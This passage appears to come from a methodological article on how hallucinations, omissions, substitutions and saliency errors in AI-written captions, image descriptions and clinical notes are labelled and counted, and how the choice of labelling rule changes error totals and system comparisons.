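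OmitEHR's importance scores could help with that judgement if they were used to flag parts of a summary that come from low-ranked sentences. Lin and colleagues did not try this, and the clinicians' reasons for rejecting suggestions indicate that the scores are often wrong.

The tool-assisted judge in VIABLE looks for redundant output using only the text, not the video. This should catch repetition, but it can't catch "The tiles are blue" when a pan is burning nearby, because nothing in the sentence reveals the pan. Vague filler is also hard to catch. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) finds that the later parts of long captions often become generic instead of containing more hallucinations. A generic sentence such as "The room has a homely feel" takes up the listener's time but contains little that a verifier can mark as false.

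Developers also have very little data for testing a saliency label. DOCENT has none, and nobody knows how consistently Rios and colleagues' annotators used their "irrelevant" tag. A developer could measure how often a verifier agreed with those tags, but not whether the tags were a sound standard.

For now, verifiers can reduce human work but not replace it. In the kitchen example, a verifier can handle the dog by checking the photo and the towel by checking the reference. A person who knows why the user asked still has to judge the tiles and the clock.

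## Errors that fit more than one category

Suppose a description of the burning kitchen reads "The pan is steaming. A person reaches for a towel. A child stands in the doorway." The first sentence is false, and it leaves the reader unaware of the fire. An annotator could record a hallucination, an omission or both.

### A wrong claim in place of a right one

The sentence about the pan is a substitution, which published rules count in three ways.

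| Rule | Hallucinations | Omissions | Substitutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the wrong claim | 1 | 0 | no such label | 1 |
| Give substitutions their own label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Count the wrong claim and the missing fact | 1 | 1 | no such label | 2 |

When a text replaces a correct fact with a wrong one, DOCENT's annotators count only the wrong claim, because they imagine each mistake corrected before they look for omissions. Huidrom and Belz (2023) gave these substitutions their own label, but Huidrom and colleagues (2024) counted both the wrong claim and the missing fact.

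Whether a substitution counts as one error or two can change which system has fewer errors. Suppose system A makes ten substitutions, while system B makes six inventions and eight plain omissions. A has fewer errors if each substitution counts once (10 against 14) and more if it counts twice (20 against 14).

Automatic scoring often counts a substitution as two errors, even though nobody decided that it should. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for safety-critical language, accepts an extracted value only if its text and label exactly match a correct one. If a message mentions runway 27 and the system extracts runway 72, the missing 27 is a false negative and the unmatched 72 is a false positive.

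The table applies the same matching to the kitchen's three essential facts and shows the F1 for each description.

| Description | Matches | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steaming pan, towel, child | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Towel, child | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fire, towel, child, invented dog | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

Under exact matching, a description that omits the pan scores better than one in which it is steaming. That seems right in this case, because false reassurance is worse than no mention of the pan. But if the list contains "a girl stands in the doorway" and the description has "a boy" instead, exact matching also scores the description below one that never mentions a child, even though the reader at least learns that a child is there.

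Substitutions can make up a large share of errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts 59 audit entries that experts confirmed as hallucinations. A numeric threshold was wrong in 25 of them, and the strength or logic of a recommendation was wrong in another 14. If those 39 were also counted as omissions of the correct threshold or recommendation, the total would rise from 59 to 98.

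Some researchers label errors by their severity. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), a study of speech recognition, counts a wrong word as a hallucination if it changes the meaning significantly, but not if it merely sounds like the right one. A wrong word can do both, as when "fifteen" becomes "fifty", so annotators need to know which test to apply first.

Some annotation schemes use a separate label, distortion, for content that is partly right. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2024) studied short texts that a language model wrote from lists of facts. One list was about Nurhan Atasoy, who lives in Turkey and won the State Award for Superior Achievement. The model called her "Guran Ataturk", changed "Achievement" to "Excellence" and left out Turkey. Annotators recorded two distortions and one omission.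 Without the distortion label, they might have recorded the two distortions as omissions, as hallucinations or as both, which would give three errors in total in the first two cases and five in the third.

Across 12,886 texts, they recorded 9,096 omissions and 9,034 distortions, so counting distortions as omissions would almost double the omission total. (The researchers had selected texts in which a program suspected an omission, so these are not typical rates.)

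The annotators had no fixed threshold for how wrong a name or number had to be before it counted as missing. According to one list of facts, NASA selected Alan Shepard in 1959, but two generated texts gave the year as 1957. One annotator marked "1959" as mentioned and another marked it as distorted. Marking it as omitted would also have been defensible, since 1959 appears in neither text.

### True but too vague

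"Something is on the stove" is true of the photo but does not tell the reader that a pan is burning, so the fire is an omission. By the set definitions, the sentence is also a saliency error, because the photo supports it and it is not on the list of essential facts. The vague sentence would then produce two errors, as many as the false sentence about steam can.

Counting two errors seems too harsh, because the sentence is about the right thing and is only imprecise. An evaluator can avoid counting the second, a saliency error, by exempting any claim that an essential fact entails. If a pan on the stove is burning, then something is on the stove, so the sentence is exempt. No essential fact entails that the tiles are blue, so mentioning their colour is still a saliency error.

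An evaluator could also give partial credit by splitting the fire into two facts, that a pan is on the stove and that it is burning. "A pan is on the stove" would then get half the marks for the fire while leaving out the only urgent part, so the two facts would need different weights.

Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) evaluate AI-written clinical notes in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, and count a fact as omitted even if only part of it is missing. In one test, they deleted a modifying phrase from each of 36 reference notes, which would usually leave a vaguer sentence. An AI judge reported an omission at that spot in 30 of the notes.

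A vague sentence can even be counted as false. *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had annotators mark each sentence of AI-written video captions as correct, incorrect or unknown, then sort the errors in the incorrect sentences into ten categories. One category, "action", covers both wrong and incomplete descriptions of what someone does. If a person grabs a towel and the caption says only that they move an arm, an annotator could mark that true sentence incorrect. Kim and colleagues count incorrect sentences as hallucinated, so the omission would raise the hallucination rate.

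### Right content in the wrong place

If a pan catches fire 40 seconds into a kitchen video and the caption puts the fire at 10 seconds, the caption includes the essential event but gives the wrong time.

In Kim and colleagues' scheme, annotators use the label "order" for an event that does not happen at the stated time but does happen elsewhere in the video. They use "illusion" only for events, objects and actions that never appear. The distinction is useful to a developer because a model that puts real events at the wrong time has a different problem from one that describes events that never happened.

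The same caption can contain anywhere from zero to two errors, depending on who checks it:

- A checker who ignores timing finds no error, because the pan does burn.
- An annotator following the rule in *VidOmni-Bench* finds one order error.
- A checker who treats each ten-second window separately finds a hallucination in the early window and an omission in the later one.

The order label takes more work, because the annotator has to search the rest of the video before deciding that an event was invented. An annotator who stops searching too soon will mark a misplaced event as an illusion. The benchmark's videos run from four seconds to 90 minutes. In a sample of 30, checking the captions required watching 54% of each video on average.

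Annotators agreed moderately (kappa = 0.50) on the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "unknown", but this figure does not measure whether they would agree on which errors were misplaced events and which were inventions.

Repetition raises a similar problem. Two of the captioning models sometimes wrote the same sentence over and over. Annotators judged the first occurrence normally. If the video moved on and the model kept repeating the sentence, they marked every later copy incorrect, with the label "frequency". Twenty copies of "the pan is burning" after someone has put out the fire would therefore count as 20 incorrect sentences, although they come from one fault. If the pan were still burning, the copies would be true but redundant.

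Clinical notes can contain a similar error that doesn't involve a timeline. Notes have fixed sections, including the history (what led up to the visit) and the assessment and plan (what the clinician concludes and will do next). Clinicians often complain about content in the wrong section, and Gupta and colleagues divide this complaint into more specific errors. They label a diagnosis in the history section "leakage", and if the diagnosis is also missing from the assessment, they count an omission as well. The kitchen video caption could be labelled the same way, with an order error at ten seconds and an omission for the missing fire at 40.

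### Wrong about something that doesn't matter

If a description says "The tiles are green" when they are blue, it gets wrong a detail that someone facing a fire would not need anyway. Under the set definitions, this is only a hallucination, because a saliency error has to be true of the source. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, also classify such errors by their inaccuracy rather than their irrelevance. If a model mentions an irrelevant object and misidentifies it, they record a recognition error, as they would for a relevant object.

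Under this precedence rule, correcting hallucinations can increase the number of saliency errors. Suppose a system adds ten unneeded details to a description, four of them false. These count as four hallucinations and six saliency errors. If a developer corrects the four false details, the description improves, but it now has ten saliency errors and no hallucinations. Labelling each false, unneeded detail as both errors avoids this, because the saliency count stays at ten and only the hallucination count changes.

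It can also be hard to say whether a false detail is unimportant. In one film frame, an early Gemini model mistook a lamp on the wall for a second gun. The lamp is background, but a second gun would change the scene. The steaming pan is the reverse, since steam would hardly matter but the fire behind it does.

An annotator could therefore treat a false claim as important if the reader would need to know either the fact it misstates or the claim itself, if it were true. The gun and the steam would count as important, but the green tiles would not.

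### Unseen, misread or left out

If a description never mentions a child who is in the scene, it has an omission, whatever the cause. The system may have failed to detect the child, mistaken them for a coat on a hook, or recognised them and left them out anyway. The first two are failures of vision and the third is a poor choice of content, so they need different fixes.

Murlidaran and Eckstein tried to tell these causes apart by questioning models after they had written their descriptions. They used 200 images, half of them everyday photos and half film frames showing complicated social situations. For each image, 20 people wrote a description and 50 others voted on which was best. An object was relevant if it was in the scene and the winning description mentioned it. When a model left out a relevant object, the researchers proceeded as follows:

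1. They asked whether there was an object at that spot, for example in the hands of a particular person. If the model did not see one, they recorded a detection error.
2. They asked what the object was. If the model named it wrongly, they recorded a recognition error.
3. If the model named it correctly, they recorded a "scene understanding error", meaning that it could recognise the object but had not mentioned it.

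They tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025. The five newest, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made very few errors of any of these kinds. One exception was a Gemini model that recognised a hospital ward but did not mention it. The four oldest made many more errors, especially on the film frames. For those four, the researchers examined the object detector's output instead of asking questions, so they did not compare the old and new models on the same test.

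They also scored how closely each description matched the winning human one in meaning. Descriptions without any of the errors averaged 0.71, compared with about 0.41 when the model had failed to detect or recognise something and 0.47 when it had recognised something but left it out. Most of the errors came from the older models, so these averages are weak evidence about current systems.

A model that correctly answers a later question about an object can recognise it when prompted, but may not have registered it while writing. A question about what someone is holding narrows the search and suggests that there is something to find. Some objects in the "recognised but unmentioned" group were therefore probably overlooked the first time. If the model still misses an object after such a hint, that is better evidence of a detection failure, although the model might have misread the landmark that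 the question uses to locate the object.

The researchers told the newer models to write one sentence and avoid objects that did not help explain the scene. A model that recognised the hospital ward but left it out may have been following that instruction, having rated the ward as less important than the human writer did.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a stricter test of recognition. They ask the model whether the image shows, for example, a particular species of moth, then ask again with three wrong names. The model passes only if it accepts the right name and rejects the other three, which screens out models that tend to say yes.

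Their study uses questions about images that also require outside knowledge, such as where a pictured insect is native to. If a model recognises the insect but answers wrongly, the researchers repeat the question with the insect's name in it. They label the error an "unrecallable fact" if the model now answers correctly and an "unknown fact" if it is still wrong. In tests of four open models, many failures occurred even though the model could recognise what was in the image. Unknown facts were usually the most common outcome, at 37–38% of questions about famous people, places, logos and paintings and 51–64% of questions about plants and animals. Unrecallable facts made up 13–21% of questions across the two sets.

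Vo and colleagues also tried to predict these outcomes from the model's internal state just before it began to answer, which is closer to measuring what it had registered at the time. They trained small classifiers, called probes, and scored them out of 100. The best probe for recognition averaged 86.7, compared with 74.5 for random guessing. But the best probe for separating unknown from unrecallable facts scored 53.5, compared with 49.8 for guessing. Vo and colleagues call their labels "operational", meaning they record the results of particular tests and may not identify the true cause of an error.

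Faille and colleagues had earlier used probes to study omissions in texts written from lists of facts. They looked at the encoding, the numbers the model converts its input into before writing. Their simplest probe replaced one name or value in the input with a marker for "unknown" and measured how much the encoding changed. If the model had encoded an item only weakly, removing it should make little difference. In 68% of cases, removing an item that the text had omitted changed the encoding less than removing the items it had mentioned, against 50% expected by chance.

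A trained probe detected omitted items with an F1 of 0.69. The same kind of probe scored 0.97 on items that had never been in the input, so the omitted items had left some trace. This suggests that some information was lost before the model wrote anything, though the evidence is correlational and the models, BART and T5, are very old by current standards. Probes trained on omissions also worked poorly on distortions, and vice versa, which gives some support to labelling the two separately.

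Even a perfect probe could show only that information about the child was present in the model, not that a choice about what to mention caused the omission. It is safer for annotators to record the omission and keep any explanation of its cause in a separate field.

### One label, several labels or separate questions

Evaluators can deal with overlaps by forcing a single label, by allowing several, or by asking separate questions and working out the labels afterwards.

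Giving each fault a single label makes totals easy to interpret, since each fault counts once, but it requires a precedence rule. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* uses a "most proximal cause" rule, which selects the one fault whose correction would make the answer right. The judge, GPT-4o, was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, which is not always enough to identify the cause. For example, if a model reports two wheels instead of six, a judge without the image cannot distinguish missed wheels from a counting error.

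The definitions also overlap, because wrong counts appear under both "semantic drift" (the right object with a wrong detail) and "spatial error". Among 100 wrong answers by the larger model to questions about images, GPT-4o labelled 28 as semantic drift and 24 as spatial errors. The paper leaves spatial errors out of its percentages, so semantic drift makes up 52% of the main labels. Counting all the spatial errors as semantic drift would raise its share to 67%.

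A program that assigns the same labels by fixed rules does worse on some questions. When asked whether some boats were seaworthy, the smaller model wrongly answered that they were not. It had plainly recognised the boats, but the program labelled the error "object blindness" because the answer lacked the expected word "yes". Human annotators also break precedence rules, as when CaptionBench's annotators gave two labels to a misread camera movement.

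Exclusive labels can also make a verifier look worse than it is. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), a paper on errors in recitations of the Quran from memory, counts a correctly located mistake with the wrong label as one false positive and one false negative. If a verifier finds all ten errors in a text and flags nothing else, but labels three differently from the annotators, its F1 is 0.70 instead of the 1 it would get if labels were ignored. The paper reports scores both ways, which shows how much of the disagreement is about labels. *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020) takes a similar approach. Its organisers looked first for an exact match, then for an overlapping mistake in the same category, then for one in a different category, and recorded which kind of match they found.

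Allowing several labels for one fault preserves more information, but it inflates error totals unless those labels are recorded as belonging to the same fault. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, includes a prompt for a judge to score each response from 1 to 10 for hallucination and again for omission, so the judge never has to choose between them. But two high scores don't show whether one substitution caused both or the response had two unrelated faults.

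With separate questions, annotators assess the text before naming any error. For each claim, they judge whether the source supports it and whether it concerns something the reader needs. For each essential fact, they judge whether the text conveys it. The table compares the three approaches on five faults, each taken from a different description.

| Fault | One label | Every label that fits | Supported? | Needed? | Essential fact missing? |
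|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pan is steaming" | hallucination | hallucination, omission | no | yes | yes |
| "Something is on the stove" | omission | omission, saliency error | yes | yes | yes |
| Fire reported at the wrong time | order error | order error, hallucination, omission | no | yes | yes |
| "The tiles are green" | hallucination | hallucination, saliency error | no | no | no |
| Child never mentioned | omission | omission | no claim to judge | no claim to judge | yes |

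The same five faults can produce five labels or ten, depending on the labelling rule. Recording the answers separately gives three unsupported claims, one unneeded claim and four missing facts, which an evaluator can combine under whichever rule a comparison requires. But the steaming pan and the mistimed fire get identical answers, so a video evaluator needs another question about timing. The annotator also has to link the false claim about steam to the missing fire to record that they were one mistake.

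Gupta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether AI judges do better with narrower questions, though they tested for misplaced content, not whether content was supported or important. They moved one sentence into the wrong section in 126 copies of clinical notes. A judge given only the complaint "Content is in the wrong section of the note" found every moved sentence but also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes. Four judges, each asked about one pair of sections, found 109 of the 126, and each flagged between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes.

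Much of that difference came from more careful instructions. The researchers then gave both versions equally detailed instructions and tested three models on three of the four section pairs. They scored each version by the share of moved sentences it found minus the share of unaltered notes it flagged:

| Model | One broad question | Separate questions, averaged | Separate questions, any flag fails the note |
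|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Separate questions were better at identifying a particular fault but worse at deciding whether a note had any fault, because their false alarms added up. They also cost about four times as much, at $24.71 per 1,000 notes compared with $5.90. Splitting the complaint by type of content instead of by pair of sections brought back most of the false alarms. Some of those alarms may have been real errors, since the unaltered notes were not perfect.

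Vo and colleagues also found that separate decisions worked better. Four yes/no probes, applied in sequence, scored 49.2 on average at sorting answers into five outcomes, compared with 41.2 for a single probe that chose among all five. The comparison favours the sequence somewhat, because they used the test results to pick the best probe for each decision.

People can disagree even on simple questions. In Gupta and colleagues' study, clinicians judged whether each sentence of a note was supported and whether each fact from the consultation was wrongly missing. When a second clinician repeated this for ten notes, kappa was 0.41 for unsupported sentences and 0.61 for missing facts. Across all 40 notes, the number of unsupported sentences rose from 44 to 102 after a reviewer reconsidered the cases where the clinicians and an AI judge disagreed. The reviewer could see the judge's verdicts, which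 may have influenced the result.

One broad question takes less effort and may work better for a quick check of whether a description needs attention. Evaluators who want to compare systems or decide what to repair are better off keeping the separate answers and linking each wrong claim to the fact it replaced. They can then count the steaming pan as one error or two without asking anyone to look at the photo again.
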